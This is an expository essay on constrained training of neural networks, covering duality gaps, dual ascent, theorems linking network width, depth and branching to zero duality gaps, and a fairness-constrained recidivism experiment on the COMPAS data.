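# Does greater model capacity make constrained training more reliable?

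## Constrained training, the duality gap and model capacity

Ordinary training of a machine-learning model minimises a single loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. Constrained training minimises one loss subject to upper limits on one or more others, such as the difference between two groups' error rates or the average harmfulness of a chatbot's replies. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) lists applications that include sparse image classifiers, fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models.

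Constrained training of neural networks is nonconvex, so it lacks a property that classical methods for handling constraints rely on: any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its loss is no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. A body of theory holds that capacity compensates for much of this, because the nonconvex problem behaves more like a convex one as the model can represent a wider range of functions. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) says that these problems have a "small duality gap due to the high expressivity of neural networks". Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, go further and argue that rich models also ease the problem of training runs that end with a constraint violated.

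Other results suggest that greater capacity can make constrained training less reliable. In experiments reported in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), a fairness penalty cut the gap between two groups' false negative rates from 48% to 37% in a very narrow network, but had almost no effect in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves, for a class of such networks, that the parameters satisfying an exact requirement at every input make up a vanishingly small part of those that fit the data. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, identify a conflict in the theory between the duality argument, which needs a very large class of functions, and learning from a limited sample, which needs a small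 one.

Some of this disagreement is real. Some of it comes from two words, "reliable" and "capacity", that different authors use for different things.

### The constrained problem and its dual

With θ standing for the model's parameters, the task is to

minimise ℓ₀(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

Here ℓ₀ is the main loss, and each constraint value gᵢ is one of the other losses minus its limit. A model is feasible if all its constraint values are zero or below. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which each loss is an average over its own population, such as one demographic group or photographs that an attacker has slightly altered. Nobody observes those populations in full, so training uses averages over samples.

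The Lagrangian folds the constraints into one objective:

L(θ, λ) = ℓ₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λᵢ is the weight that L places on violations of constraint i. Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L over θ is an ordinary unconstrained training problem. The dual function d(λ) is the lowest value of L that any model attains for given multipliers λ. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that maximise d(λ).

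For any choice of multipliers, d(λ) is at most the constrained optimum. At a feasible model every gᵢ is at most zero, so the added terms cannot raise L above ℓ₀, and the minimum of L over all models is no higher than its value at that model. Boyd and Vandenberghe call this weak duality in *Convex Optimization*, and it holds whether or not the problem is convex. The duality gap is the constrained optimum minus the dual optimum, so it is never negative. The gap is usually zero for convex problems, which is called strong duality, but this is not guaranteed in general for nonconvex ones.

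The dual problem is attractive because it is concave even when training is badly nonconvex, so any local maximum is also a global one. For a fixed model and a single multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, with height ℓ₀ at λ = 0 and slope g. The dual function d(λ) is the lower edge of all these lines, one for each model that the parameters can produce, and the lower edge of any collection of straight lines is concave. The shape of the loss in θ affects only which lines are in the collection. The inner step is still hard, because finding the lowest line at a given λ means training a network.

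That structure suggests an alternating algorithm, dual ascent:

1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Train the model to minimise the Lagrangian at the current multipliers.
3. Measure the constraint values of the resulting model, and replace each λᵢ by λᵢ + ηgᵢ, or by zero if that number is negative. The step size η is a small positive constant.
4. Return to step 2.

The multiplier on a violated constraint therefore rises, and the multiplier on one with slack falls. In practice, few people train the model to completion between multiplier updates. Chamon and colleagues updated the multiplier once per pass through the data when they trained an image classifier to withstand small malicious alterations of its inputs. The multiplier climbed above 200 early in training and finished between 0 and 0.5, which no constant weight could reproduce. Training this way took two to five times as many passes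 as standard training against such attacks.

The theory also relies on strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which requires that some model satisfy every constraint with room to spare. In a convex problem, this guarantees that there is no duality gap. In a nonconvex problem, it guarantees only that the best multipliers are bounded. Suppose that the main loss lies between 0 and B, and that some model meets every constraint by a margin ξ. At the best multipliers, the Lagrangian of that model is at most B minus ξ times the sum of the multipliers. The dual optimum is no greater than this Lagrangian and no less than d(0), which is at least 0, so the multipliers sum to at most B/ξ. If B is 1, the bound is 10 for a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.001.

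Without any margin, sampling error alone can make constrained training return the wrong solution. Chamon and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate models whose true losses are 1/16 and 1/8. Both satisfy the true constraints, but both meet one of them exactly at its limit. On a finite sample of any size, the estimated constraints exclude the better model with probability one, so even an exact solution to the sample problem is wrong.

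### Three models worked by hand

An example with a few models and one constraint, whose value must be at most 0, shows how these quantities behave. Model A has loss 0 and constraint value 1, so it is accurate but infeasible. Model B has loss 1 and constraint value −1, so it is feasible but less accurate. If these are the only models, the constrained optimum is 1, the loss of B.

The Lagrangian of A is λ and that of B is 1 − λ. The smaller of the two rises to 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and then falls, so the dual optimum and the duality gap are both 0.5. A third model, C, with constraint value 0 has a Lagrangian equal to its loss at every λ, so the effect of adding C depends on that loss.

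| Models available | Constrained optimum | Dual optimum | Gap | Minimisers of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A and B |
| A, B, C (loss 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A and B |
| A, B, C (loss 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A, B and C |
| A, B, C (loss 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | C, for any multiplier between 0.4 and 0.6 |

With C at 0.6, the gap has shrunk by four fifths, but the algorithm never returns C. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.2, it selects A until the multiplier reaches 0.6, then B, which brings the multiplier back to 0.4, then A again, and so on indefinitely (real training runs can oscillate too). The gap shrank because the constrained optimum fell toward the dual optimum, but training still produces the same models as before.

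When C's loss is 0.5, the duality gap is zero, but A, which violates the constraint, still has the same Lagrangian value as C. The Lagrangian has a feasible model as its unique minimizer only when C's loss is below 0.5.

The first two rows show that enlarging the set of models can widen the gap. With B alone there is no gap, and adding A opens one of 0.5. The theorems give an upper bound on the gap, and this bound falls as the model class comes closer to filling a suitably rich space of functions.

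The duality gap can be seen on a graph that shows each model as a point, with its constraint value on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical. The straight line from A to B crosses the vertical axis at 0.5, which is the dual optimum, and the gap is the height of the best feasible model above that crossing. The crossing corresponds to a coin flip between A and B, with average loss 0.5 and average constraint value 0. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) described this link to randomised choices in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. They added that if the points lie densely near the boundary of their convex hull (the smallest convex region containing them all), some of the options in the mixture will be good approximate solutions. This is an early form of the claim that a richer set of models helps.

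The method they were improving may find no solution, but any solution it does find is a true one. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called the approach "fail-safe" for this reason and applied it to arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets. Each minimiser of the Lagrangian is the best model for some limit on the constraint value, though that may not be the limit the user wanted. For example, A is the best model with a constraint value of at most 1.

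### Why a fixed penalty weight can miss the solution

Most practitioners skip the dual problem. They pick a weight for each constraint, add the weighted terms to the loss and train once, keeping λ fixed. In the three-model problem with C at 0.6, any weight below 0.5 yields A and any weight above 0.5 yields B.

Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where the constraint holds with equality. The penalised objective is cos x + c sin x. For c below 1, its minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives the highest possible loss. No value of c leads to the solution. In general, a fixed weight can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, and checking whether the desired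 point is one of them would require solving the constrained problem first.

Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. The same authors trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that works.

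Adjusting the multiplier is not enough by itself, as the endless alternation between A and B shows. Plain alternating updates also fail to converge on the cosine problem, where Ramirez and colleagues recovered the solution only with a damped update rule. They identify that rule with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows faster than the violation. With a standard quadratic penalty of unit strength and λ = 0.5, models A, B and C score 1, 0.875 and 0.6, so C becomes the unique minimiser without any change to the set of models. *AL-CoLe* (2025) builds a learning theory on the augmented Lagrangian and proves strong duality under mild conditions. Rahimi and colleagues object that the augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty strength to tune and needs more restrictive technical assumptions. Greater capacity is therefore only one way to reduce the duality gap.

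### Four senses of "reliable"

The weakest claim is that the *dual value is accurate*, meaning that dual ascent converges to a number close to the best loss any feasible model could achieve. A bound on the duality gap establishes this, but it does not show which model the training returns.

A stronger claim is *feasibility on the training data*. The tie between A and C shows why an accurate dual value does not guarantee it, and the theorems have the same limitation. Chamon and colleagues state that their bound on the value reached by the algorithm does not make the last model near-optimal or even approximately feasible. Their guarantee for the algorithm's output applies to a model drawn at random from all those visited during training. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which treats requirements at individual inputs, proves that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is nearly feasible and nearly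 optimal, but notes that the others need not be. Rahimi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to averaging. In a nonconvex problem, the dual determines only an average of the constraint values across several near-minimisers. In the coin flip between A and B, for example, the average is 0, but neither model has that value.

People who deploy a model need it to satisfy its constraints on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* whether a classifier that achieves 80% parity between groups in training will still do so afterwards, and answered "not quite". To address this, they fit the parameters on one dataset and set the multipliers on another, so that the error in the constraint no longer depends on the model's complexity.

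The shortfall can be much larger when the data behind the constraint are scarce. In one experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023), only 0.1% of the training examples had the group labels used by the fairness penalty. The gap in false positive rates between groups soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. When labels were plentiful, the gap stayed low on both. A constraint on a minority group is prone to this problem because it is computed from fewer examples than the main loss.

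Finally, *faithful measurement* means that the measured constraint captures what its designers intended. Many requirements concern proportions of yes-or-no decisions. These proportions change in jumps and provide no useful gradient, so training substitutes a smooth stand-in. Suppose the classifier with the 70% target was meant to give 70% of people the favourable class. A model that assigns that class a probability of 0.9 for 60% of people and 0.4 for the rest has an average probability of exactly 70%, but only 60% of people receive the favourable decision. Satisfying a constraint as measured while violating its purpose is called constraint gaming, a term that implies no intent on the model's part. Cotter and colleagues reduce the risk by using the stand-in only to update the parameters and the original constraint to update the multipliers. For stand-ins in general, Rahimi and colleagues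 find no theory guaranteeing that satisfying the stand-in satisfies the original constraint.

### Three meanings of "capacity"

Parameter count is the easiest measure of capacity to obtain and the least informative. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on random strings, which can only be memorized, could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on a different family of models. Two models of equal size can therefore differ more than fourfold in how much they can store.

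A different usage concerns interpolation, which means fitting every training example with zero error. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses "interpolation threshold" for the point at which a model has just enough capacity to interpolate. The threshold depends on the dataset as much as on the model, so a network can be overparameterised for ten thousand photographs but far below the threshold for ten billion. Large language models are often well below it. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Findings about small image classifiers that interpolate may not carry over to such a model.

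Interpolation matters for constraints because a classifier that makes no training errors has equal error rates for every group on the training data, though these rates may differ on other data. Interpolation need not be harmful. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that increases with the order of each term, can fit pure noise perfectly and still give a sensible curve when the data have a simple pattern. How such a model generalises depends on its preference for simple solutions, which cannot be determined by counting its coefficients.

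In the duality theorems, capacity means the range of functions a model can represent. It is measured by the approximation error ν, the largest distance from any function in a reference space to the nearest function the model can produce. Elenter and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden layer. Ten hidden neurons cover the continuous functions much more coarsely than a thousand do, and adding enough neurons brings ν below any given positive number. They add that ν is generally not straightforward to determine for a given network.

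The theorems also contain an estimation error ζ, the largest difference, across all models in the class, between a loss on the sample and the same loss on the whole population. A richer class can make ν smaller, but it typically has a larger ζ unless the sample grows with it. Chamon and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the richness of the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the constraints. When data are scarce, they recommend a simpler model and looser constraints.

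## Networks built from parallel branches

Theorems that measure capacity by ν compare a network with an ideal space of functions. A second line of theory analyses finite networks directly and often finds a duality gap of exactly zero. "Zero duality gap" has a narrower meaning there because the training problem has no fairness or safety requirement, only a loss and a regulariser (a penalty on large weights or a cap on their size). The multipliers correspond to that cap or to the condition that the network's outputs match the training labels.

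### Averaging many branches

A multi-branch network runs several sub-networks side by side on the same input and averages their outputs. In *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex*, Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov (2018) prove that the duality gap of such a network shrinks as the number of branches grows.

Their proof relies on the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which concerns averages of sets. If we pick one element from each of n copies of the set {0, 1} and average them, the possible results are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so every number between 0 and 1 lies within 1/(2n) of a possible average. As n grows, the averages gradually fill the space between the set's two isolated points, and this maximum distance falls from 0.5 for one copy to 0.05 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred.

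The general lemma concerns I sets in a space of m dimensions. Any point in the convex hull of their sum can be written as a sum of one point from each set's convex hull, with at most m of those points outside their own sets. For example, ten copies of {0, 1} average 0.537 if five contribute 1, four contribute 0 and one contributes 0.37. Only 0.37 lies outside its set, and even a million copies would need at most one such point.

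Each branch of the network contributes a point with two coordinates, its loss and its weight penalty. Because there are only two coordinates, at most two of the I branches can fall outside their sets, and together they make up 2/I of the average. The theorem bounds the gap by 2Δ/I, where Δ measures how far the worst single branch is from convex, so with 100 branches the bound is 2% of Δ. The branches can have any depth and any continuous activation function, and the bound holds for the whole population as well as for a sample.

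The theorem's proof requires the network's loss to be the average of its branches' losses, and most loss functions do not have this property. Zhang and colleagues use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf/τ), where f is the output and the label y is 1 or −1. They assume that the margin τ is too large for the loss ever to reach zero. The loss is then 1 − yf/τ, which has the required property because it is linear in the output. They leave other losses as an open question.

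Another experiment trained small networks on labels generated by a network with 11 hidden neurons. Gradient descent reached the global minimum in 9 of 100 runs with 11 neurons and in 75 of 100 runs with 21. This suggests that wider networks are easier to train, but the experiment did not measure the gap.

Averaging across branches can still leave a gap, as models A and B from the earlier example show. Suppose that each of n branches can be A (loss 0, constraint value 1) or B (loss 1, constraint value −1), and that both quantities average across branches. If n is even, half the branches can be A and half B, which gives a loss of 0.5, a constraint value of 0 and a gap of zero. If n is odd, the gap is 1/(2n), which equals the earlier 0.5 when there is a single branch.

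However, the same multiplier applies to every branch, so dual ascent can still alternate, now between a network made entirely of A and one made entirely of B. The dual value is exact, but the trained model can violate the constraint by as much as before.

### Exact duality with two layers

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) use a different argument for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The networks have a single output and are trained with squared error on n examples and weight decay, a regulariser proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The gap is exactly zero if the number of hidden neurons reaches a finite threshold m\*, which is at most n + 1.

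The proof has three steps:

1. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged. With the cheapest such rescaling, weight decay becomes a penalty on the absolute size of the outgoing weights, with the incoming weights limited to length 1.
2. Now allow infinitely many neurons, one for every possible set of incoming weights. Training only has to choose their outgoing weights, and that problem is convex.
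3. The network's outputs on the n examples form a point in n dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most n + 1 of the neurons can reproduce that point at the same total penalty. A finite network of that width therefore does as well as the infinite one.

This argument requires the regulariser. *Convex Regularization Behind Neural Reconstruction* (2020) shows that, without the rescaling step, the standard approach yields no tractable dual. The choice of loss is more flexible, since Pilanci and Ergen extend the result to other convex losses. For networks with c outputs, *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (2020) shows that the threshold is at most nc + 1.

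Training can still be hard when the gap is zero. The equivalent convex program needs variables for every pattern of active and inactive responses a neuron can produce across the training set. For 1,000 examples with ten features, the upper bound on the number of patterns is about 5 × 10²¹. Sampling some of the patterns gives a usable approximation, which often did better than ordinary training in Pilanci and Ergen's experiments. Ergen and Pilanci (2020) note in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that, for the related problem of finding the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, even checking whether a candidate satisfies the dual constraints is NP-hard.

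### Depth can open a gap

Linear networks multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. They represent only linear maps at any depth, so researchers can use them to study how depth affects the training problem without also expanding the set of functions the network can represent. In *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) calculated the duality gap for linear networks with several outputs. Their training problem was to find the weights with the smallest weight-decay penalty that fit the training data exactly.

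The formulas depend on the singular values of the smallest linear map that fits the data, which are the factors by which the map stretches space along its main directions. For a network of depth L, with the norms of the early layers capped at 1, the optimum is (Σσ^(2/L))^(L/2) and the dual optimum is Σσ, where σ runs over the singular values. If the singular values are 8 and 1, the dual optimum is 9 at every depth, while the optimum is 9 with two layers, 11.2 with three and 14.7 with four.

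Neither formula includes layer width. Each hidden layer needs at least as many neurons as there are non-zero singular values, here two, but extra neurons make no difference. Widening both hidden layers of the three-layer network from 2 neurons to 2,000 adds millions of parameters but leaves the gap at 2.2.

Wang and colleagues state that the gap vanishes when the singular values are equal, but their formulas give 2.83 and 2 at depth three for two singular values of 1. The gap vanishes only when there is a single non-zero singular value, which is always the case for a network with one output.

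Taking the dual of the standard network's training problem twice gives the training problem of a different network, in which many deep stacks run in parallel, each ending in a single neuron, and a final layer combines their outputs. The standard network has a duality gap because it lacks these parallel branches.

Adding branches is not enough if weight decay stays the same. Under weight decay, the minimum penalty for a branch of depth L to produce an output of size s is proportional to s^(2/L). At depth three, splitting an output equally between two branches raises this penalty by 26%, which discourages the mixing that would make the problem convex. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the L-th power of each weight matrix's norm instead of its square, which makes the minimum penalty proportional to s.

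With that change, the gap is zero for linear and ReLU networks of any depth once the number of branches reaches a threshold, which is at most KN + 1 for N examples and K outputs. For 50,000 images in ten classes, this bound is 500,001 branches, though the threshold may be much lower. The proof covers only exact fitting of the training data, but the authors expect it to extend to general losses.

*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves a version of this result for any convex loss in parallel networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Ordinary weight decay is enough because shrinking a neuron's incoming weights does not change its output, so only the penalty on the output layer matters.

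| Network | Loss | Regulariser | Width condition | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I averaged branches of any depth (Zhang and colleagues) | Hinge with a margin so large that it is linear | Cap on the average of convex weight penalties | None | At most 2Δ/I |
| Two-layer ReLU, one output (Pilanci and Ergen) | Squared error, extending to other convex losses | Weight decay | At least m\* neurons, where m\* ≤ n + 1 | Zero |
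| Standard linear, depth three or more, several outputs (Wang and colleagues) | Exact fit | Weight decay | Every hidden layer at least as wide as the rank of the fitted map | Positive if that rank is two or more |
| Parallel linear or ReLU, any depth (Wang and colleagues) | Exact fit | L-th power of weight norms | At least m\* branches, where m\* ≤ KN + 1 | Zero |

Parameter count alone therefore does not determine the gap. Greater depth can create a gap that adding neurons to each layer does not change. Adding parallel branches, with a suitable regulariser, removes it.

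The duality gap also depends on the training objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is zero for deep linear networks without parallel branches when the loss is squared error and the penalty on powers of each layer's singular values is sufficiently weak. In *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026) construct an exact convex program for unregularised linear networks of any depth and width, although programs of this kind are hard to solve in general. The claim in the paper on spiking networks that single-branch networks "do not admit convex reformulations" is too strong, because a gap in one dual does not rule out a different convex form.

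### What behavioural constraints would require

No published proof appears to extend these zero-gap theorems to training with separate limits on a model's behaviour, though much of the argument could carry over for two-layer networks. If every constraint is a convex function of the network's outputs on a fixed, finite set of inputs, the problem with infinitely many neurons remains convex after the constraints are added. Let N be the total number of inputs used in the loss or in a constraint. By Carathéodory's theorem, a network of at most N + 1 neurons can match the infinite network's outputs on all of those inputs, and therefore its constraint values.

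A proof would have to establish three things:

- The finite and infinite networks have the same constrained optimum.
- They have the same minimum of the Lagrangian for every choice of multipliers on the behavioural constraints.
- The constrained problem is strictly feasible.

The first two should follow from the replacement step if weight decay remains in the objective and the optima exist. The third depends on the data and the limits. For deeper networks, the proof would also need parallel branches and the modified regulariser.

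Many of the requirements that people care about are not convex. Limits on one group's average squared error and on the difference between two groups' average scores are convex, but a limit on the difference between the groups' error rates is not, because error rates change in jumps. Replacing each error rate with a smooth convex loss does not solve the problem, since the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex.

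The Shapley–Folkman route would instead require each behavioural constraint, like the loss, to be an average over branches, which in practice means it must be linear in the output. With m such constraints and one weight cap, at most m + 2 branches could fall outside their sets. Zhang and colleagues replace the two exceptional branches in their proof with real ones and stay within the weight cap because the weight penalty is convex. Behavioural constraints are generally not convex in the weights, so the replacement could violate them by an amount proportional to (m + 2)/I. A proof would also need enough slack in the constraints to allow for that violation.

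Some related work also applies the two-layer programs to behaviour. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) uses them for adversarial training, which computes the main loss on maliciously altered inputs, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses them to learn from preferences. Neither task by itself requires a separate limit with its own multiplier. *Everywhere Learning* does treat such limits and includes a theorem with exact strong duality, but the theorem assumes that the problem is convex.

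Extending the two-layer result could give an accurate dual value and also, if the main loss is squared error on all N inputs, ensure that the constraints are satisfied on the training data. This loss has a unique minimum in terms of the outputs on those inputs, so every global minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers would produce the same outputs there and satisfy the constraints. Training would still have to find a global minimiser, and the guarantee would not cover new inputs. Ergen and Pilanci plot four networks that reach the same optimal regularised training cost on one small dataset but make different predictions between the data points.

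## Recidivism prediction: does a small gap yield a model that meets the constraint?

In the two-layer argument, every minimiser of the Lagrangian has the same constraint values because the main loss is squared error. Elenter and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for general networks, with losses averaged over the whole population. Greater capacity lowers their bound on how far a minimiser can violate the constraints. They illustrate the theorem with a network that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend.

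### Oscillation on the COMPAS data

The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The dataset takes its name from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. The network's inputs include each defendant's past offences, gender and race. Its main loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the outcome that occurred.

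Each constraint concerns a single change to gender or race, such as replacing "Male" with "Female", with all other inputs kept the same. The network makes a prediction before and after the change, and the constraint limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The limit was 0.001, roughly the divergence between a prediction of 50% and one of 52.2%.

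This requirement is a form of counterfactual fairness. A network with no access to gender or race would satisfy all the constraints, because they vary only those two inputs and hold the others fixed, so its prediction would stay the same. Elenter and colleagues argue that hiding gender and race would not guarantee this kind of fairness, because other inputs correlate with both, but that correlation has no effect when the other inputs are fixed. Since a network could meet the constraints this way, the experiment is better evidence about optimisation than about fairness.

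The network had 64 hidden neurons and was trained for 400 iterations. Accuracy settled about halfway through. From then on, each constraint except one was violated in 30 to 45% of iterations, and at least one constraint was violated in 85% of them. Stopping at a random iteration in that period would therefore have given a 15% chance of a model that satisfied every constraint.

The theorem concerns the size of violations, but these percentages only count them. A network that exceeds the limit by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it tenfold.

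### Why earlier guarantees needed a random draw

Dual ascent controls each constraint only on average over the run. After an update with step size η, the new multiplier is at least the old one plus η times the constraint value. If the multiplier starts at zero, then after T updates it is at least η times the sum of the T constraint values. The average constraint value is therefore at most λ/(ηT), where λ is the final multiplier. With a step size of 0.1 and a final multiplier of 10, the average is at most 0.01 after 10,000 updates.

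Individual models can still alternate between violating the constraint and satisfying it with room to spare, as A and B do in the hand-worked example. Averaging the solutions fixes this in a convex problem, but averaging the weights of several neural networks may not.

Earlier guarantees for nonconvex problems therefore applied to a randomised predictor, which keeps the models from the whole training run and picks one at random for each prediction. Elenter and colleagues object that this requires storing a growing collection of models and makes decisions harder to explain. Two defendants with identical records could receive different predictions. Many researchers had kept only the last or the best model and found that it performed well, and the theorem is an attempt to explain why.

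### A trade-off curve with a single minimiser

Models A and B tie at the best multiplier because no model lies below the straight line between them. Suppose instead that the available models form a curve, with one model for every constraint value c from −1 to 1, and that the model at c has a loss of (1 − c)²/4. A and B are the ends of this curve, and the best feasible model is at c = 0, with a loss of 0.25.

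The Lagrangian is now (1 − c)²/4 + λc. For a multiplier between 0 and 1, it has a single minimiser, at c = 1 − 2λ. Substituting that value gives the dual function λ − λ², which peaks at 0.25 when λ = 0.5. At that multiplier, the only minimiser is the feasible model c = 0, and the duality gap is zero.

Dual ascent now converges. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.2, it selects models with constraint values 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, each 60% of the one before. After ten updates the value is 0.006, though every model along the way violates the constraint.

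With a step size of 1, however, the algorithm alternates between A and B forever, even though the gap is zero and the minimiser is unique. Oscillation in a real run can therefore come from the step size as well as from the shape of the problem. Elenter and colleagues report a single step size for their multipliers, so we can't use the COMPAS percentages to separate the two causes.

The curve also shows that imperfect approximation can lead to a constraint violation even when the duality gap is zero. At λ = 0.5 the Lagrangian is 0.25 + c²/4, which is nearly flat around c = 0. Suppose a network can reach the curve only at c = −0.2 and c = 0.2, and its loss is 0.01 above the curve everywhere else. The Lagrangian then has its minimum, 0.26, at c = −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so training may return a model that violates the constraint by 0.2. The duality gap is still zero because the constrained optimum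 has also risen to 0.26.

If the error in the loss were 100 times smaller, at 0.0001, the same construction would still allow a violation of 0.02, because the possible violation shrinks only with the square root of the error.

### The bound on the violation

Theorem 3.1 of Elenter and colleagues compares the network with an ideal solution, the best feasible function in a convex space that contains everything the network can represent. The theorem has these conditions:

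- Every loss is convex as a function of the model's outputs. It changes by at most M times the distance between two functions, and its gradient by at most β times that distance.
- The main loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at a rate of at least μ₀.
- The space contains a function that satisfies every constraint with room to spare and has lower constraint values than the minimisers under comparison.
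- The gradients of the constraints at the ideal solution are linearly independent, by an amount that a positive number σ measures.

A problem can be convex in a model's outputs and still be badly nonconvex in its parameters. Cross-entropy, for example, is convex in the predicted probabilities no matter which network produces them.

Let m be the number of constraints, and let Λ be the largest sum of the best multipliers across the problems under comparison. Chamon and colleagues had already shown that the duality gap is at most

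Mν(1 + Λ).

For any minimiser of the network's Lagrangian at the best multipliers, Theorem 3.1 adds that each constraint value differs from that of the ideal solution by at most

M [1 + (Mβ/σμ₀)(1 + Λ)] √(2mMν(1 + Λ)/μ₀).

The ideal solution is feasible, so this also bounds the violation, and it holds for every minimiser. The approximation error ν appears under a square root in the bound on the violation but under no root in the bound on the gap. The table shows the effect for one constraint, with Λ = 2 and all other constants equal to 1. Its last column gives the theorem's bound on the difference between the minimiser's main loss and the constrained optimum.

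| ν | Bound on duality gap | Bound on violation | Bound on error in main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0098 | 0.020 |

At ν = 0.01, the dual value is accurate to within 0.03, but the bound on the violation is almost 1. Lowering that bound to 0.03 would require an approximation error about a thousand times smaller.

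Stricter constraints tend to have larger multipliers, which weaken both bounds. At ν = 0.01, raising Λ from 2 to 10 increases the bound on the gap from 0.03 to 0.11 and the bound on the violation from 0.98 to 5.6. The multipliers could be much larger under the COMPAS limits. Since the divergence is never negative, it can be at most 0.001 below a limit of 0.001. A network that always predicts 50% has that margin and a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the general bound on the sum of the multipliers is 0.693/0.001 = 693, though the true sum may be far smaller.

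The proof relies on the same flatness that the hand-worked curve has around c = 0. In the ideal space, strong convexity gives the Lagrangian exactly one minimiser for each choice of multipliers. The ideal dual function is therefore smooth, and its slope equals the constraint values at that minimiser. At the best multipliers, the minimiser is the ideal solution.

Restricting the search to functions that the network can represent raises the dual function, since fewer functions compete for the minimum. The rise is at most ε = Mν(1 + Λ), because some network lies within ν of the ideal minimiser. Two effects then separate the network's constraint values from the ideal ones:

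1. The raised dual function may peak at different multipliers. The ideal dual function curves downward around its own peak, so an error of ε in height can move the peak by no more than a multiple of √ε. The constraint values of the ideal minimiser move in proportion.
2. At those new multipliers, the network that minimises the Lagrangian may still differ from the ideal minimiser. Their Lagrangian values are within ε of each other, and curvature again limits the difference in constraint values to a multiple of √ε.

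Adding the two displacements gives the theorem.

Real training reaches neither exact minimisers nor the best multipliers, and a further result allows for this. Suppose each round of training comes within ρ of the lowest Lagrangian, and the squared constraint estimates sum to less than S² on average. Then ηS²/2 + ρ is added to Mν(1 + Λ) under the square root. With the table's constants, a perfect approximation (ν = 0) and a negligible step size η, a training error of ρ = 0.01 still leaves a bound of 0.57. Greater capacity compensates for incomplete training only to the extent that it makes training easier.

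This extension applies to the multipliers with the highest dual value seen during the run, which are not necessarily the last ones. It also does not account for the error from estimating losses on a finite sample, which Elenter and colleagues leave for future work.

### What the capacity experiment varied

On COMPAS, the last network and one drawn at random from the training run had similar accuracy and constraint values, which supports keeping the last network, at least for these constraints. An unconstrained network was slightly more accurate but more sensitive to changes in gender and race.

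Elenter and colleagues then varied the model's richness and found that the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as richness increased. They varied richness by using a fixed random linear map to project the inputs to fewer dimensions, not by adding neurons, and treated a network with more input dimensions as richer.

The projection increases the theorem's ν because defendants whose projected inputs coincide must receive the same prediction, so the network can represent fewer functions of the original data. But the projection also removes information, which can lower the best achievable accuracy and change how much accuracy is lost by meeting each constraint. The multipliers can therefore change as well as ν.

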